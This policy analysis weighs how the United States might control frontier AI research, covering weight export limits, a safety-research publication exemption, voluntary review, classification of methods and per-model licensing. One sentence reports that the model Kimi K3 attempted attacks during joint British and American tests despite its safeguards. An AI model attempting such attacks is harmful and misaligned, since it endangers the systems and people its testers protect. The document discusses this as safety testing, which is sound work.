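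Model weights would give China the most immediate advantage. A copy of the newest American model would end the American lead in capability as soon as Chinese engineers could run it, although their shortage of chips would limit how widely they could use it. A training method helps only after another expensive training run. Safety findings may even benefit the United States when rivals adopt them. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks in the joint British and American tests, so Americans could gain if Moonshot, its developer, learned to build better ones.

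The last criterion affects the result most. The newest American weights meet it until another developer releases a comparable model without secure controls. Older weights don't, because anyone can download an equally good model. The evidence on methods is much thinner because the measurements compare finished models. Chinese developers might have equally good methods but be behind because they lack chips. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) says the simplest explanation for the Chinese company Z.ai's results is that it is very good at what it does. The House committee's finding about extraction is evidence against that explanation.

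Safety research comes from many sources. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), for example, had contributors from Meta and from the Chinese companies ByteDance and RealAI.

The criteria therefore support restricting the newest and most capable model weights for a limited time and leaving most safety findings open. The case for restricting methods is unproven, and the panel would have left research unrestricted in such cases. A company could still keep its methods secret for its own reasons.

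### Exempting published safety research

The Commerce Department could promise not to require export licenses for safety research that a lab intends to publish. The nearest precedents are NSDD-189 and the fundamental research exemption in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Labs that decide paper by paper what to publish can't be sure of the EAR exemption, so a new rule could presume that safety results will be published. Foreign employees could then discuss those results from the start. The rule would leave any controls on weights and source code in place.

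This is close to what Anthropic already does with its safeguard tests. Ord's prediction about leaks supports sharing early. If rivals will be close behind the leading lab, that lab will have little time for safety work just before it builds a very powerful system. Zaidi and Dafoe add that secrecy undermines the trust that cooperation requires.

The exemption's most likely failure is that companies would publish little more than they do now, because it would remove a legal obstacle but leave the commercial ones. Companies might also describe work that mainly makes models more capable as safety research.

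Some safety tests would need their own exception. Homeland Security News Wire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) points out that testing a model for chemical weapons or hacking capabilities could reveal controlled information to the person running the test. The exemption could cover a test's overall results but exclude instructions for making a weapon or carrying out an attack.

Joint projects might not need a new rule. NSF and DARPA are setting up AI Forge, a forum that links frontier companies and universities with the needs of intelligence agencies. Unclassified research that an agency funds through the forum could already fall under NSDD-189.

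### Voluntary review before publication

Labs could agree to send papers on certain topics to an expert agency, which could request changes but not order them. The NSA reviewed cryptography papers this way, and the arrangement worked because the field was small and the agency understood it. Frontier AI partly meets these conditions, since the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) counts only about five frontier labs. But thousands of researchers elsewhere work on related methods, and one office could not read all their papers.

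Government review of models, which the June 2026 executive order made voluntary, is a different task but would draw on some of the same experts. The Institute for Security and Technology studied a proposal to require testing by CAISI before a model's release. Under the proposal, CAISI could not block a release, and a company could go ahead if the agency missed its deadline. The requirement's effectiveness would therefore be limited by CAISI's staff and tools.

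Frontier AI models also follow one another quickly. R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026) cites a median of 49 days between a leading lab's frontier releases in 2026, down from about 170 in 2023. The Corson panel's 60-day review would take longer than that, so a lab could release a model while officials were still reviewing the paper about its predecessor.

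The larger problem is that reviewers would see only what companies had already decided to publish. The companies' most valuable methods would probably never reach the agency. Reviewers might catch a careless disclosure about hacking, but officials would still have a poor picture of the field.

### Classifying a few methods

Congress could list a few kinds of AI research that officials may classify even when a company pays for the work. The Atomic Energy Act is the nearest precedent. Mark and Scher call research classification a sound policy for containing dangerous AI, though they don't say it should take priority. They propose pairing it with government approval for releasing models.

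A ban on publishing research would be hard to defend in court. Judges would probably treat it as a prior restraint, so the government would have to show that publication posed a "direct, immediate, and irreparable" threat to public safety. University research would be protected, while a company's research might receive weaker protection.

Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. If so, the government would have the most legal difficulty controlling methods, and the Corson criteria also give it the weakest case for controlling them. Courts have not settled the question, because the *Bernstein* ruling on encryption code never became binding.

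Classification could also take researchers away from the most important projects. Qian reports that people of Chinese origin made up 35.7 percent of the top AI researchers in the United States in 2025. Some are probably citizens who could get clearances, but many others might have to leave a project once officials classified it. Supporters of classification can answer that even imperfect secrecy can delay rivals. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* notes that stolen secrets may become outdated, so protecting newer ones can still help.

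A narrow category of classified methods might also widen, because an official who fails to classify a dangerous method risks blame, while the research lost to excessive secrecy is hard to see.

### Licensing one model at a time

Officials could keep issuing orders for individual models, as the Commerce Department did with Anthropic's in June 2026. This lets them act quickly against one risk and stop when it passes. But few companies can plan around such orders. The National Law Review describes a private letter of April 2025 that restricted Nvidia's H20 chip, after which the company took a $5.5 billion charge. Sales resumed in July without any public document.

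Foreign customers may turn to models that Washington can't shut off. At the G7 summit in June, France's President Macron warned that a country able to "turn off the switch" overnight would also hurt its own AI companies. By mid-2026, Chinese models handled about 61 percent of the text processed through OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many models, though fear of a cutoff can't explain most of that use. The House committee attributes the use of Chinese models to their low cost, near-frontier performance and ease of customization.

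A published test would make licensing more predictable. The January 2025 rule on model weights exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open one, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. The exemption resembles the Corson panel's requirement that the United States be the only source. If open models caught up at the average pace Epoch AI reports, a new model's weights would leave the controls after about four months.

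If officials compared models by a single overall score, they could lift controls on dangerous weights too early, because an open model might match an American one on general questions while remaining far worse at hacking. They would need to compare particular capabilities and publish at least the general standard.

Limiting the rule to weights would let foreign customers keep using the model over the internet, which the June order did not allow. But a licensing rule can't prevent theft, so the labs would also need better security. RAND, which studied seven American security regimes in industries such as nuclear power and chemicals, warns that overly strict requirements could limit innovation and create barriers for small firms.
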